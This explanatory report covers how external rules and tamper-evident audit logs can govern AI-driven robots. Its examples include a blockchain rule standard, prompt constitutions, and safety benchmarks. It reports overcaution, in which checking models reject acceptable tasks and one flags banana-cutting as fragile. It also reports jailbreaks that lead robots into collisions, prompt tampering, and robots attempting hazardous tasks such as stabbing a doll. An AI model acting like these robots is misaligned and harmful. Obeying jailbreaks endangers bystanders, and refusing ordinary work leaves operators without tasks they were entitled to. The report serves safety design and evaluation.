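# Auditable logging and external policies for autonomous robots

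## What does it mean to govern and record a robot from outside?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its next action and moves without a person steering each movement. Most robots still repeat narrow sequences that engineers programmed in advance, but a growing number plan with AI models, often large language models like those behind chatbots. These robots can turn an ordinary request into a series of actions that no engineer wrote down, which makes them more useful than earlier robots but also harder to predict.

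An external policy is a set of rules for a robot that people write, store and change outside the model that plans its actions. An audit log is a record of what the robot sensed, decided and did, in a form that lets an outsider reconstruct events later. The two depend on each other, because an investigator learns little from a log without knowing which rules were in force, and rules have little value if nobody can check whether the robot followed them. "Outside" means outside the model and often outside the company too, since the people who want to read the rules and logs may include a regulator, an insurer or someone the robot has hurt, as well as its maker and its operator (the person or organisation that runs it).

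Researchers often call these machines embodied AI. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. The paper also describes the term as partly a marketing label and says the field grew out of decades of ordinary robotics.

### From an instruction to a movement

An imaginary hospital delivery robot has a wheeled base, cameras, a laser scanner and a compartment for trays. A nurse loads a tray and tells the robot to take it to ward 4. When the robot is halfway down the corridor, a person steps out of a side room into its path.

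The robot handles the whole trip by running one loop. Its sensors deliver images and distances, from which software estimates that there is a corridor, a closed door and probably a person about three metres ahead. The planner is the software that turns an instruction and a view of the scene into steps. Its original steps were to drive to the lift, ride up one floor, follow the corridor and hand over the tray, but it now changes the current step to "wait". The controller turns that step into motor commands, here a falling speed for each wheel. The sensors then take a new reading, and the loop starts again.

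Commercial systems already divide the work this way. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a planner, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls a "high-level brain" for robots. A developer streams live video to the model and connects it to the robot's navigation software and controllers as "tools", which are functions the model can call. The model calls a tool for each step, monitors the result, and then moves on or tries again. In Google's tests, it halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear, much as in the corridor scene.

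The receiving controller may be a conventional program or a learned model. The most prominent learned kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version as converting vision and language input into motor control. The method comes from language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perlo and colleagues explain that a VLA treats control as the same kind of prediction, with images and words as input and movement as the result. Some of these models run entirely on the robot, because many jobs cannot tolerate a slow or missing network connection. Rules and records have to work under the same conditions, since a check that needs a distant server cannot run in a lift with no signal.

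### Two meanings of "policy"

In robotics papers, a "policy" is a learned controller, written as π(a | o), the probability of each action a given an observation o. A hospital administrator who asks for the robot's policy wants a document with rules in it. Both senses can appear within a few pages of each other. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy learning" for training a controller and "policy-constrained execution" for holding a robot to written rules.

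In this report, "controller" means the learned function and "external policy" means the rules. A hospital can read its external policy, argue about a clause and amend it. A learned controller consists of millions or billions of numbers, and changing its behaviour generally means retraining it and testing the result.

### Where a rule can sit

Suppose the hospital wants its robot to stop whenever a person is within one metre and wait until the way is clear. The maker could train the model to do this by showing it many examples of robots stopping for people. Training can produce sensible behaviour in situations that no rule-writer thought of. But it only gives the robot a tendency to stop. There is no written rule for an inspector to read, and the hospital cannot change one metre to two without going back to the maker.

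The operator could instead put the rule in the prompt, the text that the planner receives along with its task. Anyone can then read the rule and change it in a minute, but the planner may still misapply it or follow conflicting text or speech instead. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which robots inherited language models' vulnerability to "jailbreaking", where a user words a request to get around the model's safety training. A jailbroken robot can deliberately cause a collision.

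A guard is a component separate from the planner that checks an action against the external policy and can allow, change or stop it. If the planner proposes to squeeze past the person, the guard refuses the command, whatever reasoning or persuasion led to it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same approach to office software by governing what an AI agent may do rather than what the model can be induced to output. A malicious instruction then fails if it needs an authority the agent lacks. In the hospital, a visitor might persuade the planner to detour through the pharmacy, but the guard would still keep the robot out.

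Another reason for the separation, Qin and colleagues argue, is that safety rules scattered through prompts, control code and learned behaviour are hard to standardise, audit, verify or transfer between settings. An action that is harmless in simulation may be unsafe on a real robot, or may need a person's approval in a shared space. If the rules are in a separate layer, an operator can change them for each setting without changing the model.

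The separation has a drawback, since a guard usually has less information about the situation than the planner. A strict one-metre rule could freeze the delivery robot in a narrow corridor just as staff need to bring a bed through. A guard also can't protect people if the planner can send commands to the motors without going through it, or if the sensors miss the person. Makers therefore tend to combine methods, so it helps to identify which one a given safety feature uses. When Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a robot near a person, the planning model itself detects the person and calls the stop function. That is evidence that the planner works as intended, but not that a separate guard would stop the robot if the planner failed.

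A separate choice is whether to store the text of the rules on the robot, on the operator's server or on a public blockchain.

### Why physical action changes the problem

Much of the thinking about guards and audit comes from work on software agents that send emails or edit databases, where a check at the moment of the request often suffices. A robot's trip to ward 4 takes minutes, and a corridor that was empty when the guard approved the route may be full of people half a minute later. Qin and colleagues tested the effect of such changes in 1,000 randomised simulation trials, comparing their own design with five alternatives. The designs that checked actions in advance were about equally good at doing so. When conditions drifted during execution, only the design that kept monitoring caught violations as they happened, detecting 61.3 per cent of them. Unsafe continuation, in which the simulated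 robot carried on when it should not have, fell from 100 per cent of cases to 22.2 per cent.

Physical actions are also hard to undo. Qin and colleagues observe that a blocked message in a software system has "no physical residue", whereas a dropped object or a collision has lasting physical effects. Even refusing to act has consequences. A robot that may not continue falls back to what engineers call a safe state. For a wheeled robot on a level floor, a controlled stop is usually enough, but the same stop in the doorway of an emergency exit is a hazard, and a two-legged robot that cuts power to its joints falls over.

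Even a precise rule such as "Stop if a person is within one metre" depends on sensing, because the robot can only estimate where people are and whether a shape is a person at all. Perlo and colleagues describe how a VLA can misidentify an object in view and then make a plausible but unsafe plan based on the mistake. They also stress the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in real surroundings.

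Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 was right 57.4 per cent of the time when asked to place video frames of a task in one of five bands of progress, from barely begun to nearly complete. It identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size would hardly matter in a record of when the nurse took the tray. But if braking depended on a judgement with the same error, a robot travelling at one metre per second would cover almost the whole of the hospital's one-metre margin before it reacted. A guard that relies on the same cameras and perception software as the planner is subject to the same perception errors, however carefully its rule is written.

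### Logs and audit logs

Nearly every robot keeps a log, typically a stream of error messages, positions and motor readings that developers use to find bugs. Its format may change with a software update, the robot may overwrite it when storage runs short, and the maker can usually edit it. These properties don't bother developers, but they are a problem for an investigator who has no particular reason to trust the maker.

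An audit log has a fixed format, known coverage and protection against alteration. Tallam distinguishes audit records by their purpose. They are evidence, produced from the start for auditors, regulators and incident responders, so they should be structured, complete and tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. Tallam traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic principles for secure systems, one of which is that a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

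If the delivery robot brushes against the person in the corridor instead of waiting, and knocks them over, an ordinary log might contain an obstacle warning, a change of route and a list of wheel speeds. An audit log would hold a decision record, a single entry linking what the robot sensed, the version of the rules in force, the action it chose and the command it sent. An investigator can use that entry to distinguish faults that would look the same to a witness. The scanner may have failed to detect the person, or it may have detected them while the robot was still running last month's rules, which had a shorter stopping distance. The planner may have proposed squeezing past and the guard allowed it, or the guard may have ordered a stop and the brakes failed. The hospital, the robot's maker and the supplier of its AI model would each prefer a different explanation, so none of them should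 be able to rewrite the entry.

### What robots could do by late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented as the company's most capable. The release included results from a trial with Mercedes-Benz, in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with a 96 per cent success rate, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the hands and arms. The job was to take metal brackets from bulk bins and place them in containers in the order the production line needed them. The Chinese business reporter 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, noted that the trial was a proof of concept and that Google had not disclosed the number of attempts, their duration or the speed of the line. A 96 per cent success rate means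 one attempt in 25 fails, but without those figures we can't tell whether that is a failure every few minutes or every few hours.

General-purpose language models have begun to control robots, though they were not designed to. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints across ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

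Results on physical machines are lower but rising fast. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks repeated 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent, against 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and was the first model in that test to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that relative capability on its index of robot benchmarks rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising by a factor of 2.4 in the preceding year. Language models now hold the top two places, though robots are still slow and most of the real-world tasks remain unsolved.

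When a language model drives a robot by writing code as it goes, the planner and controller are harder to separate. A guard designed to check steps such as "drive to ward 4" may receive only a program or a sequence of joint positions. Recording decisions is difficult for the same reason, since somebody has to define what counts as a decision.

In a 2025 paper, Perlo and colleagues reviewed policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found that those for industrial robots and self-driving cars fit embodied AI poorly. They argue that high autonomy and continuous learning strain safety-testing methods made for more predictable equipment, and that in Europe the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation already produces "confusing and tangled requirements". By Playground's count, nine of the ten highest-ranking robot controllers in November 2026 were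 less than three months old. An operator that replaces its models at a similar rate cannot rely on a safety test of the previous one. A rule enforced outside the model can stay in place when the model changes, provided that someone checks that it still works with the new one.

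## Where can a robot's rules be kept, and who can change them?

Whoever can edit the stored copy of an external policy can change the robot's instructions. If the hospital's one-metre rule is a line in a text file on the delivery robot, anyone who can open the file can change the rule, and they may leave no trace.

The robotics software company OpenMind has built a system at the opposite extreme, which puts the rules on a public blockchain where anyone can read them. Founder Jan Liphardt's answer to people who find humanoid robots frightening is that "the laws governing this machine's actions are public and immutable" (BlockEden.xyz, 2025). The robot's owner can give them the blockchain address that holds the rules.

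### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on many computers run by different people. New entries go into blocks, and each block contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break every later link. The computers add a block only when they agree on it under a shared procedure. To change old entries, an attacker would have to gain control of much of the network instead of breaking into one company's server.

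A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and keeps its data there. Anyone can read the data, but the program can restrict some of its functions to particular accounts. An authorised account can change the rules by adding entries that replace earlier ones, which remain permanently on the blockchain. The fee for adding an entry rises with its length, which discourages long rulebooks. OpenMind uses Ethereum, a large public blockchain designed to run such programs.

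### How a robot joins a rule set

*ERC-7777*, an Ethereum Request for Comment by Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues (2024), proposes a standard for putting robot rules on Ethereum. Its goal is for humans and robots to form "societies" with shared rules, partly because a robot has no birthplace or passport to settle which laws apply to it. The standard defines two interfaces, which are lists of functions that a smart contract must offer so that other software can use it. IUniversalIdentity describes a single robot, and IUniversalCharter holds the rules and a list of members.

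A robot's identity contract records its manufacturer, operator, model, serial number and a public key. The designers intend the matching private key to stay in a secure chip on the robot. To confirm that a machine is the one on the ledger, someone sends it a random number, the chip signs the number, and the contract checks the signature against the public key. The record can also hold signed fingerprints of the robot's firmware and operating system, one from the original setup and one updated as the software changes.

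To register a robot with a charter, its owner adds each rule to the robot's identity contract, which records that the robot agrees to follow it. The identity contract then sends the full rule set to the charter. The charter calculates a hash of the set, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and looks for a published version with the same hash. If it finds one, it checks each rule in turn with the identity contract. If the identity contract confirms that the robot has agreed to every rule, the charter registers the robot under that version number.

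The standard calls this last step a compliance check, but it checks only for agreement. In the reference code that Ethereum publishes with the standard, the function returns "true" for any rule that the robot's owner has added. The code stores a separate compliance status for each rule, but the check never reads it, so a robot would pass even if its owner had recorded repeated violations. The code assumes that human members comply.

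In a forum discussion of the proposal, Liphardt and colleagues said they want a robot's behaviour to be assessed off the blockchain, because doing it on the blockchain could be too complex and expensive. A "trusted updater" would examine the robot and write the result to the ledger. The example code gives that job to the robot's owner, though the team says any trusted party could do it. An independent inspector would be more convincing than an owner assessing their own robot, but everyone would then have to trust the inspector, much as they trust lift and boiler inspectors.

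Only the account that owns the charter can change the rules, which it does by publishing a new version. Each version is a complete rule set rather than a list of amendments. It receives the next version number, and the old versions stay on the ledger. Robots that joined under version 1 remain under version 1 until they leave the charter and join again.

Correcting a mistake can therefore be awkward. Suppose the hospital runs a charter, and version 2 accidentally sets the stopping distance at 10 centimetres instead of 100. The hospital can publish version 3, but it can't delete version 2, and new robots can still register under it. It also can't restore version 1 by republishing the same text, because the reference code rejects any rule set it already holds. It would have to alter the wording slightly or direct its robots back to version 1 by number.

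The reference code has other gaps. The function that withdraws a robot from a charter doesn't check who is calling it, so any Ethereum user could withdraw any robot in good standing. The code also can't run as published because several variables are undefined. It is an illustration for developers, and a working contract such as OpenMind's has to differ from it.

A participant in the forum discussion asked whether giving an owner this much control defeats the purpose of using a decentralised system. Liphardt and colleagues agreed that decentralisation matters and said they expect charters to be managed by organisations whose members vote. However, the standard leaves that choice to each developer, so a single company can own a charter and rewrite the rules whenever it likes, as it could on its own server, although everyone can see the changes it makes on the ledger.

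### From the ledger to the planner

OM1, OpenMind's open-source software for running robots, fetches rules with a component named GovernanceEthereum. According to OpenMind's documentation, the component sends a request to a computer on the Ethereum network, calling a smart contract's getRuleSet function with a version number. The reply is a string of hexadecimal digits, which GovernanceEthereum converts to text, removing any unprintable characters. OM1 then inserts the text into the prompts of the language models that choose the robot's actions, along with descriptions of what the sensors have detected.

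The rules begin with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his science fiction. A robot must not harm humans or allow them to come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. OpenMind adds an instruction to be kind and respectful, and another to stay at least 50 centimetres from humans "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". OpenMind doesn't specify who may give that instruction, so a passing visitor might qualify. The contract stores all of this text as one rule, so the owner has to replace the whole text to change 50 centimetres to 100, and a robot cannot agree to the distance without also agreeing to the Three Laws.

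OpenMind's example request specifies version 2 by number. If the owner published version 3, a robot sending this request would keep receiving version 2, whether the amendment was good or bad, until somebody changed the robot's software. The contract can also return the number of the latest version. A robot that looked up this number first would adopt whatever the owner had published most recently, even if nobody at the hospital had tested it.

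The ledger is also only one source of instructions. OpenMind's *Configuration* guide describes the file that sets up each robot. The file lists GovernanceEthereum as one input among others, such as cameras and laser scanners. It must also contain a governance field, where the developer writes the robot's laws directly. Both sets of rules can reach the model, which has to reconcile them if they conflict. Without changing the public rules, someone with access to the file could add a sentence that contradicts them or remove GovernanceEthereum from the list.

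The same OpenMind guide advises developers to handle urgent tasks, such as collision avoidance, in fast control loops that run separately from the language models.

### What OpenMind built and observed

*A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the system on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. One model described the camera images in words and another transcribed speech. Software combined the results into a short message and sent it to a language model on a remote server, along with the rules from Ethereum and an instruction to behave like a friendly dog. The model answered with simple commands such as "turn left" or "stretch". The robot combined its observations only once a second, but the team found its behaviour surprisingly rich. For example, it asked people whether it could sniff things.

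Because the models communicated in English, people could follow the robot's reasoning and change its behaviour by editing a word. Even primary school children could see how to turn the robot from a dog into a cat. This is convenient for a robot's owner, but anyone else who could reach the prompt would also need little skill to tamper with it.

Zhong and colleagues report that the model often mentioned the rules in its output and that the robot consistently behaved safely. When people tried to trick the robot by holding up a phone with the words "bite me", it didn't take them literally. These observations are informal, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials or compare the results with the same robot running without the rules, so the safe behaviour might have come from the language model's own training. The team acknowledges that the rules strongly influence the robot's actions but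 do not determine them, since the model can give different answers to the same input.

The team also gave the model distance readings from a laser scanner so that the robot would avoid obstacles, but the robot turned towards them instead. When asked why, the model replied, in character, that it wanted to sniff the dangerous object. The team fixed the problem by adding context to the readings, for example that a human was 32 centimetres away and looked scared. Someone who had read only the rules on the ledger could not have predicted either result, because both depended on how another part of the prompt described the scene.

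### The standard and the software since 2024

ERC-7777 was still under review in December 2025, more than a year after it was proposed. The last post in its discussion thread dates from 17 November 2024, according to a forum listing on Ethereum Magicians. OpenMind says it is "exploring" the whole approach.

The contract in OpenMind's documentation is on Holesky, a test network where developers can try out software without spending real money. Ethereum Foundation's *Holešky Testnet Shutdown Announcement* (2025) warned that most of the network's remaining computers would shut down two weeks after the network completed an upgrade called Fusaka. Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Testnet Announcement* (2025) scheduled that upgrade for 1 October, which put the shutdown around mid-October. In March 2026, OpenMind's *Asimov Governance* page still listed Holesky as the rules' location.

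Developers were still working on the component. Release notes from OpenMind (2026) for that same month list a new Ethereum connection address for it, new tests, and a fix to stop it from blocking other software while it waits for a reply. But OpenMind has since rewritten OM1 in the programming language Go. By mid-2026, OpenMind's *OM1* page described the older Python version as no longer maintained and warned that the Go version still lacked several of the Python version's features. GovernanceEthereum is documented as Python code, so an operator who switches to the Go version needs to check that the robot still fetches its rules.

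### Four places to keep the rules

Most operators will never need a blockchain to store their robots' rules. The simplest method would be for the hospital to write its rules in a prompt file on each robot. It could also use a signed and versioned configuration file. The author signs each numbered version with a private key, and the robot won't load a file if the signature doesn't match. A third option is a central policy server, a computer that supplies the current rules to every robot in the building.

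| Where the rules are | Who can amend them | Who can see the change | What happens offline | How to correct a bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt file | Anyone who can edit files on the robot | Often nobody, unless someone keeps old copies | The robot carries on as usual | Edit the file on every robot |
| Signed, versioned file | Whoever holds the signing key | Anyone who receives the file | The robot uses its last valid copy | Sign a new version and deliver it to every robot |
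| Central policy server | The server's administrators | Administrators, and anyone they allow to read the change history | The robot needs a saved copy or must enter a safe state | Change it once, and connected robots receive it |
| Smart contract | The account or group that owns the contract | Anyone who reads the ledger | The robot needs a saved copy or must enter a safe state | Publish a new version and move each robot to it |

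The delivery robot has no signal in the lift, so it needs a saved copy of any rules kept on a server or in a smart contract. That copy can go out of date. If the hospital finds that a one-metre distance is too short and doubles it, a robot in a basement with no reception will keep using the old distance. The hospital could make saved copies expire, but a short limit would strand robots during a network fault and a long one would let them run on old rules. A limit of several hours might suit delivery robots, with a person sent to stop any robot that misses an urgent change.

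Software also has to distinguish between having no rules and failing to fetch them. OpenMind's loading function returns an empty result when a request fails, and the rest of the program must handle that result. If the program treated it as an empty rulebook, a bad connection could leave the robot with fewer restrictions. Using the last valid copy is safer, and a robot that has never received one shouldn't start work.

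Even with signatures, someone could copy last year's file, which is genuinely signed but sets a shorter stopping distance, and load it back onto the robot. To prevent this, the robot can reject any file with a lower version number than the one it already has. If the hospital wants to return to the old rules, it then has to sign them again under a higher number.

Central control spreads corrections and mistakes equally fast. An administrator can change a rule on a hundred robots in a minute, and so can anyone who steals the administrator's password. Requiring two people to approve each change reduces this risk wherever the rules are kept. Zhong and colleagues suggest that blockchains could support such arrangements through voting or multiple signatures, which would make the approval requirement public. Shared approval takes longer in an emergency, so an operator also needs a way to stop the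 robots immediately without changing the rules.

These methods can be combined. The hospital could sign its rules, distribute them from its own server and post only a hash of each version on a public ledger. Outsiders with a copy of the rules could then check whether it was genuine and when it first appeared. The robots would never have to contact Ethereum.

### What "immutable" covers

Liphardt's claim that the laws are immutable is true of the ledger's history. While the network survives, the owner cannot alter version 2 of the rules, but can publish version 3. A network can also close, and Holesky's operators planned to close theirs. The main Ethereum network is far more likely to last than a test network because people keep real money on it. The reference code also uses a library for upgradeable contracts, whose owners can replace the program behind an address without changing the address.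 A careful reader would need to check who can replace the program as well as who can amend the rules.

A bigger limitation is that the ledger doesn't record what the robot does with the rules. If an OM1 robot hits someone, the ledger can show that a 50-centimetre rule was public on that date. It can't show that the robot had loaded the rule, that the rest of its prompt was consistent with it, or that the robot obeyed it. OpenMind also introduced software updates over the internet in OM1 version 1.0.0, so whoever issues the updates could change the code that loads the rules without changing the rules themselves.

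A partial remedy is for the robot to log a hash of its rules every time it loads them. The reference code for ERC-7777 already has a function that lets an investigator enter a hash and get the matching version number, or zero if the owner never published that text. The robot must hash the encoded data, as the contract does. If it hashed the readable text after GovernanceEthereum had decoded it, it would produce a different value, and accurate records would look false.

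The hash of the rules also doesn't cover anything else the model receives, so the robot should log a hash of its other standing instructions, including the local governance field, and record which model was running. Even then, dishonest or faulty software could load one text and log the hash of another. A separate component that hashes what reaches the planner would make this harder. The signed firmware fingerprints in the identity contract could help show that the robot was running approved software, if someone checks them. These measures don't show whether the robot followed its rules, which an investigator can judge only from a reliable record of what it did.

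Proponents can accept all of this and still defend public rules. Liphardt and colleagues want a system in which "everyone can read what the governing rules are in plain language". OpenMind's *Architecture* page also lists traceability and accountability as benefits. People would no longer have to take the manufacturer's word for what the rules were. After an accident, the company could not rewrite a clause and claim it had always been there, and an injured person's lawyer could read the original without asking permission.

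The hospital could get most of this protection more cheaply by sending a signed, dated copy of each version to its regulator and its insurer. A ledger is more useful when the parties can't agree on who should keep the record, for instance when robots from competing companies share the pavement.

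## Do robots follow rules stated in words?

Wherever an operator stores its rules, they may reach the robot as sentences in a language model's prompt, as they do in OM1. Google DeepMind tried this on a large scale before OpenMind did. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ran 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months and collected 77,000 task attempts as training data. Most of the robots had a wheeled base, a camera and one arm. At peak, more than 20 worked at once, with one person watching every three to five robots.

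One AI model described the scene in front of a robot and named five objects in it. A language model then used that description to propose tasks for the robot. Its prompt included a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English. Some rules adapted Isaac Asimov's Three Laws. Others excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, or stated the robot's limits, such as its single arm and maximum load. Before the robot moved, a language model checked each proposed task against the same rules and could reject it.

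In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the researchers judged 31 to be unsafe or impossible. The review caught 17 of these and missed 14, which raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88 to 93 per cent. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, but the team preferred too many rejections to too few. Operators were going to perform all 14 missed tasks by remote control, and they refused.

Ahn and colleagues also tested how much difference the constitution made. They set up five scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. Of the 50 tasks the model proposed, 35 were safe and feasible with the constitution, compared with 9 of 50 without it. When the reviewing model also used the constitution, 30 tasks passed its review, and 25 of those were suitable.

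This is good evidence that written rules change what a language model proposes. But one in six of the remaining tasks was still unsuitable, and the researchers scored proposals rather than the robots' movements. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not follow its prompt, and they also relied on human supervisors and conventional robot safety controls.

### Generating rules from hazards

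People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand, so it covered only the hazards they thought of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues looked for a way to produce rules automatically. They also built the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of test questions about common-sense dangers that nobody could list in full, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

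The team started with ordinary pictures from robots and head-worn cameras. They used a model to suggest a worrying addition to each scene, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to draw it in. The model then generated several instructions for the robot, some sensible and some dangerous, and rules to prevent the dangerous ones. A picture with an added chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Other questions came from injury reports by American hospital emergency departments, and a third group posed ethical dilemmas, many from science fiction. The evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people voted on the right answer for 1,140 of them.

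Software turned thousands of rules into a constitution by going through the list and keeping a rule only if it added something new and raised no ethical conflict with the rules already chosen. A language model could then amend each rule by inventing a situation in which the rule gave a bad result and rewriting the rule to cover that case. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot surgeon that took it literally might refuse a life-saving operation. The amended version tells the robot to minimise harm.

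### What the best score means

In the test, a model receives an instruction, a description of the situation and, for some questions, an image. It must decide whether the instruction violates the constitution. Its score, which the researchers call alignment, is the percentage of its answers that match people's judgements. Random guessing scores about 50 per cent.

Sermanet and colleagues ran the test in two modes. In normal mode, the model simply answered. In adversary mode, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution strictly. This was meant to imitate a model compromised by an attacker. The best result, 84.3 per cent, is the average of the two modes. All scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

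| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

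The average overstates how much constitutions help in everyday use. In normal mode, the best constitution improved on having none by only about four percentage points. Most of the gain came from adversary mode, where the comparison is uneven. Models with a constitution had to say whether an instruction broke the rules, while models without one had to say whether it was undesirable, which is the judgement the adversarial prompt had told them to reverse. The researchers acknowledge this disadvantage.

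The adversary results are more useful for comparing constitutions. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" still works when the model's values are inverted, because following it doesn't require judging good and bad, whereas general principles depend on the model's own judgement. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal mode, higher than the Three Laws, but Sermanet and colleagues suspect that this mostly reflects what the model already knew.

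The Three Laws, which OpenMind also uses, had little effect in normal mode, and on the hospital injury questions their effect depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.7 per cent with no constitution to 87.6 per cent with the laws, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent. Amending the laws ten times made them worse overall. An operator can't assume that a more carefully qualified rule will work better, and needs to test each new version on the model that will use it.

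### Applying exact limits to a picture

A successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests more directly whether models obey an operator's instructions. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written limits for a particular robot. Under one set, each arm could carry 10 kilograms, the robot had to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and it could not lift anything heavier. The model then saw a picture of several objects and had to point to the ones the robot could lift. Pointing to a forbidden object counted as a violation.

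Models broke the rules in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The rules set much clearer limits than "do no harm", but applying them meant estimating an object's weight from its appearance or working out whether it would swing round in the gripper. The most common errors involved the shape and type of the gripper.

The same models did well when the test was entirely in words. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 per cent of the time on average. On video, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones, which is a drawback for robots that must run their models on board.

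Jindal and colleagues found that every model did better when it had more time to reason before answering. They also trained models on worked examples of reasoning about a robot's stated limits, and these models beat all the leading general-purpose ones. So an operator's written rules may work better in a model whose maker has trained it to apply such rules.

### Refusing dangerous orders

Another group of tests measures whether robots refuse plainly hazardous tasks. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) was among the first. The benchmark has 750 tasks covering ten kinds of hazard in a simulated home, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field. The most cautious of the eight systems originally tested refused only 10 per cent of the explicitly hazardous tasks. *SafeAgentBench* also found that switching to a better language model improved a robot's planning but barely improved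 its awareness of danger.

Newer models have done little better on physical robots. In September 2026 the research group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and one model built for robots, MolmoAct2, controlled real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials of five hazardous tasks, or about 7 per cent. Twenty of the refusals came from one model on one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that the requests included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals, and that the testers used no jailbreaks.

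Downing's headline gives a figure of 97 per cent, but 22 refusals in 300 trials would leave at most 93 per cent, so the figures in the two reports may measure different things. Refusals were rare by either figure. RoboHarm and SafeAgentBench use different tasks, so their percentages don't show a trend. Both mainly measure the caution that models acquire in training, so a hospital that added a rule against handling chemicals might get more refusals.

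Google has reported progress on rule-following. Hansen and Xu describe significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 in following safety instructions and detecting people, and say that it outperformed other leading models on both. With the same release, Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner while it directs a robot's other software. Parada explains that the test measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. This is closer to a robot's real work than answering questions about pictures. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that a good result doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

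Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work and lists healthcare first. The imaginary hospital therefore could not rely on it for any job in which a malfunction might foreseeably injure a patient.

Carefully worded instructions can get around rules that exist only in a prompt. Resistance to these jailbreaks is improving, at least in Google's tests. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5 per cent for jailbreak resistance when Google released a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, in November 2026.

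### How rules fail on the way to ward 4

Suppose the hospital puts four rules in the delivery robot's prompt: stay one metre from people, hand each patient their meal, take care with fragile items and keep fire exits clear. These rules can fail even if nobody is trying to trick the robot and the model has no harmful goals.

"Fragile" is vague. When Sermanet and colleagues tested a constitution on live video, the model flagged someone cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. The delivery robot might likewise refuse to carry a soft pear, or classify a glass of water as sturdy enough to take round a corner at full speed. The hospital can define the word, but a longer definition brings new borderline cases. Sometimes the right reading also depends on the site. One generated rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most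 offices but might suit a secure ward.

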